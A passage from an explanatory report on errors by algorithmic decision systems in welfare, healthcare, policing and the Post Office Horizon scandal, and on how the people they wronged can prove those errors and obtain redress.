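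One Arkansas beneficiary wrote to the state asking it to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, report that nobody in the state could explain why this person's hours of care had fallen. Beneficiaries in Idaho were similarly unable to get an explanation of their formula. Arkansas officials resisted the campaign against the system, and the state took about three years to abandon it, doing so after a state court had invalidated it. The court objected to how the state had adopted the rule, so the judgment did not establish how many hours anyone should have received.

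The supplier's coding errors clearly gave people the wrong number of hours under the state's own rules. The other cuts are harder to classify. Arkansas argued that nurses had treated similar people differently and that a formula was fairer, and some people did gain hours from it. There is no independent fact about how many hours of help a person with cerebral palsy should get, so the categories can't be checked for accuracy. Even without coding errors, the formula would have cut many people's care, and the officials who chose the hours for each category are responsible for those cuts.

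Simple rules continue to cause harm on a larger scale. When states rechecked Medicaid eligibility in 2023, after the pandemic, they improperly removed hundreds of thousands of people because of programming errors, bad data and weak oversight, according to the Petrie-Flom Center. A person may learn she has lost coverage only when a pharmacist asks her to pay.

### The sepsis patients who triggered no alert

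Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Early antibiotics save lives, so hospitals want to know who is developing sepsis before the signs are obvious. Epic, which supplies many American hospitals with electronic records, built a model that uses those records to recalculate each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

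In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The patients had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019, and developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers used an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended.

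| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| **No alert** | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| **Total** | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two-thirds of the cases. It would still have raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right. A nurse who has answered seven false alarms for each real one may respond more slowly to the next alert, so false alarms can also cause patients to be missed.

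Epic had reported that its model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it between 76% and 83% of the time. In Michigan it did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital as a real user should. That is a reasonable objection about the alert threshold, but changing the threshold doesn't improve the ranking.

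The study does not show that the model harmed the 1,709 patients whose sepsis it missed. Doctors diagnose sepsis without software, and many of those patients were presumably already receiving treatment. A miss caused harm only if the lack of an alert reassured someone who would otherwise have looked more closely, and Wong and colleagues did not measure that. Correct alerts did not necessarily help patients either. Of the 843 patients the model caught, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, so in most of the other cases the alert would have given doctors information they had already acted on.

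*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024), a later study of 77,582 stays at Michigan, explains part of the problem. The original model used doctors' orders, including orders for antibiotics, as evidence that a patient might have sepsis, so it was partly detecting the doctors' suspicion. With scores from the entire stay, the model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time. This fell to 62% with only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and with only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, the model was close to guessing. A hospital that looked only at the 87% figure could have bought the model without knowing that it worked best after staff no longer needed it.

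Epic released a revised model in 2022. STAT reported that it relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before use. These changes address the faults the Michigan researchers had found. Because of the local training, two hospitals with "the Epic model" may have systems that behave quite differently. The 33% from 2021 should not be quoted as the current product's sensitivity. The test that Kamran and colleagues devised is still the right one for each hospital to run, because an alert is not worth much unless it comes before the doctor suspects sepsis.

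Even the original model could help when a hospital organised staff to respond to its warnings. In a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) showed the model's warnings to doctors and pharmacists for some patients and withheld them for others. When staff could see the warnings, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours when they couldn't, and spent slightly more days alive and out of hospital over the following month. The trial had 598 patients and tested the software together with the pharmacists who acted on it, so the benefit can't be attributed to the software alone. It also gives no information about patients the model failed to flag.

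### VioGén and the women rated at low risk

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer completes a form with 35 yes-or-no questions, such as whether he used a weapon, has money problems or tries to control her. The VioGén system, which the interior ministry has run since 2007, weights the answers with a statistical formula and places her at one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The level determines the minimum protection she gets, which ranges from advice and occasional contact to a permanent police guard. Officers can raise the level if they think it is too low, and they reassess her as the case develops.

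Satariano and Toll Pifarré (2024) reported in *The New York Times* that police kept the system's score about 95% of the time. That agreement does not by itself show that the scores were sensible. If a woman's score is too low, her main safeguard is the officer who has just reduced her account to a 35-item checklist. Eticas, a Spanish research group that audited VioGen from outside in 2022, objected that women often have to answer soon after an attack, when they are in shock. If a frightened woman plays down the violence, the formula will give her a low score even when it is working as designed.

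Lobna Hemid went to the police near Madrid after her husband beat her. VioGén rated her at low risk, and she went home. Seven weeks later, in January 2022, he stabbed her to death. In 2016, VioGén had rated Stefany González Escarramán's risk as negligible. She had a black eye when she asked for a restraining order the next day, but the judge refused, citing the score. Her husband killed her about a month later. In 2020 her family won a judgment against the Spanish state for failing to assess her danger properly and to protect her.

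The two men are responsible for these killings. In the Escarramán case it is also fairly clear how the score contributed, because a judge used it as a reason to refuse protection. In Hemid's case, a higher score would have brought more police contact, but nobody can know whether that would have stopped him.

By the time of the *Times* report, VioGén had assessed about 814,000 women, and partners or former partners had later killed 247 of them. A judicial review of 98 killings found that the system had rated 55 of the women, or 56%, at negligible or low risk. But about 83% of the women in active cases had one of those two ratings. The other 17% accounted for 44% of the reviewed killings, so a woman rated medium or higher was nearly four times as likely to be killed as one rated lower. The comparison is rough because the killings and the active cases come from different periods. It may also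 understate how well the scores rank danger, since police give women with higher ratings more protection and may have prevented some of their deaths.

Killings are so rare that any such system will miss some. The 247 deaths are about 3 for every 10,000 women assessed. If 17% of those 10,000 women get a higher rating and 44% of the killings occur among them, police would have to protect about 1,300 women to cover each one who would be killed. By the threshold rule, a one in 1,300 chance of death can easily justify protection. But Spain cannot permanently guard 1,300 women for each one who would be killed, so who counts as low risk depends partly on how many officers are available.

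The ministry's main evidence that VioGén has helped is that repeat attacks fell from about 40% of cases to about 15% while it was in use. If the system caused even a small part of that drop, it has spared many women further violence. It is unclear from the figures how much of the drop the system caused, because Spain also created specialised courts and expanded support for victims in those years. The figures also depend on women reporting a second attack, and a woman whom police sent home the first time may not go back to them.

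The word "negligible" was itself misleading. According to the ministry's figures, 8% of women rated "negligible" risk reported being harmed again, compared with 14% of those rated "low". The formula had ranked the two groups in the right order, but a judge who read "negligible" would hardly have expected a risk of one in twelve. Spain dropped the category when it introduced a revised system, VioGén 2, in 2025.

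Most women killed by partners in Spain had never reported the man to the police, so VioGén never scored their risk. Their deaths are not false negatives of the formula, but they limit how much a better formula could help.

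## How can a wronged person prove the error and be put right?

Stefany González Escarramán's family at least knew about her risk score, because a judge had cited it. Most people wronged by an AI output know much less. Ruth Pell, for example, has only a letter that mentions "a discrepancy".

### What Ruth Pell needs

Pell first has to know that software flagged her. If she thinks a caseworker read her file and disbelieved her, she will defend her honesty and never ask whether the wage data were right. Many people arrested after a facial recognition search also don't know that software was involved, because the police report does not mention the search.

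She also needs to know the reason for the flag. If the agency told her it was querying April, she could settle the matter in an afternoon by bringing payslips that show when the school paid her. If she doesn't know the month, she has to account for her whole claim. British parents had a similar problem when HMRC sent them 73 questions about where they lived.

Pell could use the payslips to correct the wage record, but they would not show why the score was 87. If the agency replied that a dozen other facts had contributed to the score, she would need to see those facts and how the formula weighed them before she could answer. She would then need a reviewer with the power and willingness to overrule the score. Orion Newby had no such reviewer at Adelphi University, where the professor who upheld the charge against him also rejected his appeal.

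All this takes time and money. Newby's family spent a six-figure sum. Pell is arguing over a few weeks of housing benefit, so a solicitor could easily cost more than the agency owes her. A ruling against the agency's system could reopen thousands of other decisions, so the agency has more at stake than Pell does, and it can spend accordingly.

Suppose that 80% of wronged people get past each of these five obstacles: not knowing about the system, not knowing the reason, having no access to the data and method, facing a powerless reviewer, and lacking time and money. If the obstacles were independent, only 0.8^5, or 33%, would get past all of them. But they are linked. Someone who can afford a lawyer is also more likely to get the data, so the people who fail tend to be those with the least money.

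People with good independent evidence of a fact can skip most of the obstacles, because that evidence disproves a wrong output however the software produced it. Angela Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee, so she did not need to know how the face search worked. But no document can prove how many hours of care a disabled person needs, so someone disputing that number can challenge only the method used to reach it, and has to see the method to do so.

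### Idaho's secret formula

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities a yearly budget for their care. Around 2011 the state began using a new formula to calculate these budgets from an assessor's answers, and some people's budgets fell sharply. The state's notices gave the new amount but didn't explain how the state had calculated it.

Families turned to the Idaho branch of the ACLU. When its lawyers asked for the formula, the state refused, calling it a trade secret. A public agency has no competitors who could profit from the formula, but the refusal would have stopped almost anyone without a lawyer. The ACLU sued, and the court made the state hand the formula over.

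The lawyers then discovered that the formula's developers had discarded two-thirds of their historical records because of errors, a fact nobody could have learned from a single budget letter. The remaining records may have been unrepresentative. If clerks made more errors in the files of people with complicated needs, for example, the formula would mostly reflect the costs of people with simpler needs.

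People could appeal before the lawsuit, but the reviewers said they had no authority to question the formula. The reviewers could only correct wrong answers on the assessment form, so they could not help someone whose answers were all correct but whose budget was still too small.

In 2016 federal judge B. Lynn Winmill ruled that the state had violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes something away. The case covered about 4,000 people. It succeeded because the lawyers challenged the formula on behalf of everyone affected, using experts no single claimant could have hired.

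### Horizon and the subpostmasters

Britain's Post Office scandal involved Horizon, an accounting program that didn't use machine learning. Fujitsu developed it, and the Post Office began installing it in 1999. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should hold. If the branch held less, it had a shortfall.

Self-employed subpostmasters ran branches under contract. The Post Office relied on a term that made them repay any shortfall, whatever the cause, so a bug in Horizon could put someone in debt. Many paid from their savings. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so they could open the next day, which exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

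Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting on Horizon evidence, and 236 went to prison. The Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of these cases. It was the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor, so it did not have to convince anyone else before taking a case to court.

Fujitsu knew about bugs in Horizon as early as 1999. In a 2003 civil case against subpostmaster Julie Wolstenholme, an expert appointed jointly by both sides reported that faults in the system could have caused the discrepancies. The Post Office settled with her and kept pursuing other people.

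#### "The computer is always right"

A change in English law made these cases easier for prosecutors to win. Section 69 of a 1984 Act had barred computer records as evidence unless the party using them showed that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the records' contents. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that prosecutions could fail on this technicality. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section, and the repeal took effect in 2000.

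Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the rule as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant produces evidence that the software may have malfunctioned, the prosecutor has to prove that it was working.

The defendant only has to raise a doubt, but the evidence for doubting Horizon was in error logs and helpline records held by Fujitsu and the Post Office. Neither disclosed the faults it knew about. Without those records, a subpostmaster had little to offer except her own word, and a court could treat her request for them as speculation.

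Prosecutors still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so the presumption did not formally reverse the burden of proof. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued that it reversed the burden "in effect" in some cases, in a February 2026 speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In a theft case, for example, the prosecutor has to prove that money is missing and that the defendant took it. Once the court presumes that Horizon's figure is right, it accepts that the money is missing, and the person who ran the till has to explain where it went.

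Lee Castleton, who represented himself, faced a similar problem in a civil court. Horizon showed a shortfall of £25,859 at his branch in Bridlington, and he refused to pay. The judge held that because Castleton had signed the branch's accounts, he had to prove them wrong. This rule came from the law on accounts, but it had much the same effect as the presumption about computers. Castleton asked for records of other people's complaints. Subpostmasters were making 12,000 to 15,000 calls a month about technical problems, but the Post Office did not disclose details of them, and its solicitor called his request "onerous". Castleton lost in 2007, owed £321,000 in legal costs and went bankrupt. The same solicitor later told the public inquiry that the Post Office had known he could not pay and had wanted to show that it would defend Horizon.

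#### Five hundred and fifty-five claimants

A system fault is easier to recognise from hundreds of unexplained shortfalls than from one, which looks like dishonesty by the subpostmaster. The Post Office had the records that would have revealed the pattern, but many subpostmasters believed they were the only ones with shortfalls. In 2017 Alan Bates and 554 others sued together, which let them pay for experts and compare their cases. In 2019 the High Court found that the Horizon accounting system "contained bugs, errors and defects". The Post Office settled for £58 million, which left the claimants £12 million after legal costs, or about £21,600 each.

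Courts began to quash convictions from the Post Office Horizon scandal in December 2020 and had quashed 100 by February 2024. At that pace, the remaining cases would have taken about 25 more years. A television drama shown in January 2024 made the scandal a major political issue, and in May Parliament passed an Act that overturned the convictions all at once. The Act probably cleared some people who really had stolen money, and it set an awkward precedent for politicians overruling courts. But the alternative was to reinvestigate hundreds of old cases, often with missing records, while elderly people waited.

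The Act did not cover everyone. The benefits department had separately prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, and it was still reviewing those cases in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Other people were convicted on evidence from Capture, an older Post Office program. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for them, told the House of Lords that the Post Office was opposing the first Capture appeal (Parallel Parliament). The convicted woman is dead, and her elderly husband is waiting for the result.

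#### The human toll

Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, chairs the public inquiry. The Post Office Horizon Inquiry's (2025) summary of his first volume describes people's ordeal as "disastrous", whether they were wrongly imprisoned or held liable for a small sum. Some died before they received compensation. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, he found that at least 59 people had contemplated suicide and a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them. He concluded that Post Office bosses should have known that Horizon was faulty. He also criticised the Post Office and the government for an "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" to compensation, which forced people to fight a second time after proving their case.

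Payments have since grown to more than £1.2 billion, shared among 9,100 people, according to Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly*. That is an average of about £132,000, but it covers several schemes and very different losses, so it is a poor guide to what any one person received. The Post Office stopped accepting new claims for false shortfalls on January 31, 2026.

### Replacing the presumption

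Few people in the parliamentary debates defended the presumption, but it is hard to replace because so much modern evidence comes from computers. The Ministry of Justice pointed out that if Parliament simply restored section 69, the section could apply to every text message and email. In its call for evidence, the ministry proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's balances or the output of a plagiarism detector. The reform would exclude material that a device merely records, such as photographs, as well as breathalyser readings. But a breathalyser calculates its result from sensor data, so the distinction between generated and recorded evidence is less clear than it seems.

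Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, argues that the presumption should cover only kinds of instrument that courts already recognise as generally trustworthy. He points out that computer scientists do not accept a general presumption that software is reliable. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed three levels of scrutiny based on a system's complexity. Complexity alone would be a poor guide, since Robodebt's error lay in a simple division.

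Other lawyers think the presumption matters less than disclosure. They argue that if the Post Office had handed over what it knew, defendants could have rebutted the presumption and the law would not have needed changing. This is probably right about many of the Horizon cases. But a defendant has trouble enforcing disclosure when she does not know what the other side is holding back. A prosecutor who has to prove that a system works has to investigate whether it does.

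Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026 and returned in March with a narrower version, under which courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if they were satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew both proposals. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the justice minister seemed determined to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, according to Parallel Parliament. He also read out the minister's list of countries with stricter rules and observed that their courts still function. The list included France, where digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and Germany, where systems must pass formal tests.

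The bill became law on May 8, 2026, as UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026), and the presumption stayed in place. Minutes of the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026* (2026) show no discussion of computer evidence. The committee did agree that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. If the same limit applies to computer evidence, new rules might make prosecutors disclose more about their software without removing the presumption in its favour. More disclosure would at least partly answer Baroness Kidron's question in the March debate about how a defendant could challenge an output without proper access to the system.

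In the United States, a proposed Rule 707 would instead require machine-generated evidence to meet the reliability standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. The committee responsible revised the proposal in May 2026 and held it for further study (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*).

### When a score counts as the decision

Most people never reach trial, so their right to an explanation from the institution matters more. EU data protection law restricts decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and significantly affect someone. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents, and it gives the person rights to human intervention and to contest the result. Green objects that a human signature can put a decision outside rules like this.

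The European Court of Justice partly closed that gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused a woman credit after receiving her SCHUFA score. She asked the company how it had calculated the score, and it gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no way to get an explanation, because the lender that made the decision did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have owed her an explanation. The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The ruling leaves open how much weight a score must carry before it counts, so an agency whose caseworkers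 reject a third of all flags could argue that the rule does not apply to it.

In February 2025 the court decided what kind of explanation people are owed. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court said she was entitled to a clear and concise account of the procedure and principles Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. Neither the formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. Dun & Bradstreet might satisfy the rule by telling her how different data would have changed the result.

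That sort of explanation would solve Pell's problem. If the agency told her that her score would have been 30 had her April wages carried two dates instead of one, she would know immediately what had gone wrong. She still wouldn't know whether people who score 87 usually turn out to have cheated. She would need the agency's test results to find that out, and she might have no right to see them under this ruling.

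The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's. National law cannot deny access in every case that involves a trade secret. Idaho's blanket refusal would have failed this test. For high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision, even if the decision was not fully automated.

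Britain has since moved the other way. The court's recent rulings do not bind British judges, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits fully automated decisions, which were previously generally restricted. The old limits remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. In other cases, an institution may automate a decision if it informs the person, lets her respond and contest the result, and provides human intervention when she asks for it. The Act treats a decision as automated when it has no "meaningful" human involvement, which should include decisions where an employee merely clicks "approve". But these safeguards mostly apply after the decision, so a British agency could suspend Pell's benefit before hearing from her, and she would have to live on her own money in the meantime.

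### What Australia and Michigan paid

Australia's first Robodebt settlement refunded what people had paid towards unlawful debts and gave them about A$112 million more, which they received in 2022. The judge who approved it thought a blunder was a more likely explanation than a conspiracy. At that stage the claimants had little evidence of what officials had known. The royal commission then used its legal powers to obtain internal documents and question the officials, and the claimants' lawyers went back to court.

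On June 23, 2026, the Federal Court approved a second settlement that requires the government to pay another A$475 million. Shared equally among more than 400,000 people, that would be less than A$1,200 each, although only those who registered by May 2026 can receive it. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* explains that people can choose between a fixed payment, due between October 2026 and March 2027, and an individual assessment of their losses. Those who choose an assessment should start receiving payments in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the government stopped the scheme. The settlement also sets aside up to A$60 million for administration, including assessing claims. That is more than half of what people received in 2022.

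People receive a fixed sum sooner and don't have to prove their losses, but it is too little for someone who lost a home. An individual assessment can compensate for that loss if the person still has the paperwork. People who have already spent years looking for old payslips may reasonably take the smaller fixed sum.

In Michigan, Grant Bauserman sued the state's unemployment agency in 2015. The state argued that he had missed a short deadline for such claims. In 2019 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the deadline ran from when the state took his money, not from when it sent its earlier notice of a fraud finding. Otherwise people who never saw the notice could have lost their right to sue before they knew about the accusation. In 2022 the court held by a narrow majority that people could claim damages from the state for violating their constitutional right to due process. The state agreed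 to pay US$20 million only after that ruling. Bauserman and the other claimants had spent seven years mostly establishing that they were allowed to sue, although the agency had long since admitted that most of its fraud findings were wrong.

### Who knew about Robodebt

The royal commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In March 2026 the NACC (2026) announced that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager in the department that ran the scheme, had intentionally misled officials at the Department of Social Services who were preparing the proposal for Cabinet in 2015. It also found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at the Department of Social Services, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, during an investigation in 2017.

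The findings that people were intentionally misled show that not everyone involved in Robodebt sincerely trusted a bad calculation, since intentionally misleading someone requires knowing or believing that the truth is otherwise. The social services department already had legal advice against averaging in 2015, so misleading its officials removed a possible source of objections. The Ombudsman could have exposed the problem from outside in 2017, but the scheme continued for another two years.

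The findings do not show how far up the government this knowledge went. The NACC concluded that the other four people had not engaged in corrupt conduct, which has a legal definition. An official who ignored warnings or avoided asking questions could have behaved badly without meeting it. The findings are also not criminal convictions. The NACC made no recommendations because it thought existing reforms were enough to prevent the same conduct.

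In Britain, individual responsibility is further from being settled. Williams (2026) explains in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that he spent most of the months after the hearings on the first volume, and the rest of his report was still unfinished that July. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for it before they recommend any charges. Rose (2026) reports in *Legal regulators' Post Office probes "could fail" due to lack of powers* that in October the board that advises on compensation expressed concern about whether legal regulators have the powers to investigate the lawyers involved.

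### Passing the blame

After a harmful error, a vendor can say that its customer should have checked the output. The customer's managers can say that the vendor vouched for the product and that staff had the final decision, while the staff can say they were told to use it. Each may be partly right, and together these claims can leave nobody responsible.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the blame for an automated system's failure often falls on a person who had limited control over it. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Its speed sensors iced over, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude. They made serious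 mistakes, but blaming only them ignores how the automation had left them with little practice at this kind of flying.

The subpostmasters who used Horizon were in an especially bad position because they both operated the system and were affected by it. They had to use software they had not chosen and could not inspect, and their contracts required them to pay for its errors.

There is still a case for holding some operators liable. They are often the last people who can prevent the harm, and some make it worse by hiding what they know. The detective in *Osorio* lost his immunity, at least for now, partly because he may have left information out of a warrant request, and he had full control over what he included. But Pell's caseworker had only twelve minutes for each file. Fining him would not give him more time, and he might respond by avoiding whichever mistake his employer punishes.

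Managers have much more control because they choose the system, set the threshold and the workload, and receive the complaints that could reveal a pattern. The usual objection to making the institution pay is that the money comes from taxpayers, so the people who made the decisions lose nothing. Beamish estimated that the Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money defending Horizon. Compensation therefore may not deter managers unless those who conceal faults also face personal consequences. This is why the NACC's findings and the British police investigation matter, even though they bring the victims no money.

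Vendors often learn of a fault first and can fix it for every customer. Liability would give them a reason to act, and would make disclaimers like the one in Rite Aid's contract less attractive. Fujitsu knew of Horizon's bugs for years, yet in February 2026 Chakrabarti was still asking ministers what the company had done to repay taxpayers and victims. But a vendor cannot control everything a customer does. If a university punishes students on a detector score alone, against the supplier's written advice, the university is mostly at fault.

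A new EU directive on defective products, which member states must apply from December 9, 2026, makes it easier to sue vendors. It treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume that the product was defective. This is almost the reverse of the English presumption that computers work correctly. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to property or data. It could help a patient injured by faulty medical software, or a subpostmaster who became mentally ill, but it would not compensate someone for a false debt or a wrongly refused benefit alone.

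For losses like those, there is a good argument that the institution should pay first and then seek the money from the vendor. Pell has no contract with the company that built the risk formula and may not know its name. She should not have to work out whether the fault lay in the formula, the threshold or the payroll data before she gets her rent money back. The agency can investigate that far more easily than she can. But an agency that must pay for every proven error has a reason to make errors hard to prove, as the Post Office did, so it would also need a duty to disclose the records.

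## Would people be better off if humans decided without the machine?

An agency that had to pay for every proven error might switch off its software and let caseworkers decide whom to investigate. That would protect people like Ruth Pell only if the caseworkers did less harm without the software. Researchers have compared human judgement with formulas for decades, and the formulas have usually done at least as well.

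### How well people decide on their own

*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI and courts, reports that asylum judges differ enormously in their decisions even when cases are assigned at random and each judge sees much the same mix of people. In experiments, professional judges have also neglected base rates and favoured people from their own group. In one experiment on bail, a rule with only two factors best described how 75.5% of the participants decided, although judges often say they weigh many. A judge who decides this way is also applying a formula, but an unwritten and untested one.

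*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of predictions about health and behaviour. Each study compared experts' own judgement with a fixed procedure, such as a statistical formula. The procedures were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the procedures were substantially more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and the experts in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

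One advantage of a formula is that it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same facts. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) found signs of this advantage in American bail hearings, where judges decide whether to jail a defendant until trial. A model trained to predict the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, presumably because it left out their day-to-day inconsistency.

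The researchers' main model predicted whether a defendant would misbehave if released, which mostly meant failing to return to court. Nobody knows how jailed defendants would have behaved, but similar cases went at random to strict and lenient judges, so the people lenient judges released gave some indication of how those jailed by strict judges would have behaved. In a simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Following the model could also reduce racial disparities. Judges released defendants with a 75% predicted risk nearly as often as those with a 48% risk. They were too lenient with high-risk defendants on minor charges and too harsh with low-risk defendants on serious ones.

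If the simulation is right, unaided judges were jailing many people without making the public safer. Human errors can be as hard to see as a machine's, because a defendant jailed by mistake cannot prove that he would have come back to court.

### What recent trials found

The most convincing recent result comes from Swedish breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

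Screening can also find cancers that would never have caused harm, so the researchers counted cancers that emerged between screening rounds. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI screening was not substantially worse. AI also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial compared radiologists with and without AI, so it does not show what would happen without radiologists.

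*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenya with a less clear result. The trial included 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma and often have no doctor to consult. About half had a tool that used GPT-4o to read their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the estimate slightly favoured the tool, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

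Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits found that officers with the tool recorded better diagnoses and treatment plans. One officer, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that after the tool prompted her, she heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. She said she would otherwise have sent the child home. A trial of this size can easily miss large benefits that only a few patients receive.

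Other medical results are mixed. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 75% of consultations with AI and 65% without it. But the review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a randomised trial of 50 clinicians in which GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning. Both models are old by now, and a newer one would probably give better advice, but that advice would help patients only if clinicians followed it.

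### When people ignore a correct output

*Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. It is roughly the opposite of automation bias, and it can harm people who would have been better off if the decision-maker had followed the output.

In Kenya, experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings and judged 918 safe and appropriate. The officers fully followed only 195 of the 1,000, partly followed 573 and ignored 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified. The officers saw the patients in person, so they may have had good reasons they did not write down. Still, if they ignored many sound warnings, the trial may understate what the tool could have done.

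People also reject good advice for reasons other than aversion to algorithms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists acting as second readers dismissed 13 cancers that AI had correctly marked. In six of those cases they did not know that the first reader was AI, so they may have disagreed about what the image showed. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* (Playford, Brescacin and colleagues, 2026) tested software that identified all 100 severe cases of a narrowed heart valve among 200 scans. Five cardiologists who used it did not diagnose the condition more often, but they referred patients for further tests more appropriately.

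Bail judges have also overruled good advice. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared judges in a large American city with the algorithm that advised them, holding each judge's release rate fixed. For 90% of the judges, overriding the algorithm led to more missed court dates and new arrests than following it would have. The average increase was 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance at choosing whom to release.

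The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They made better use of facts it did not have, and in a survey they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a different defendant had been arrested for a violent crime while out on bail.

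People who accept wrong outputs in experiments and people who reject right ones in hospitals and courts both have trouble distinguishing good outputs from bad ones. Advising them to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, will not help them do this.

### Would these gains reach Ruth Pell?

The argument for trusting systems runs from tested formulas to better decisions and from better decisions to better-off people. Each step can fail.

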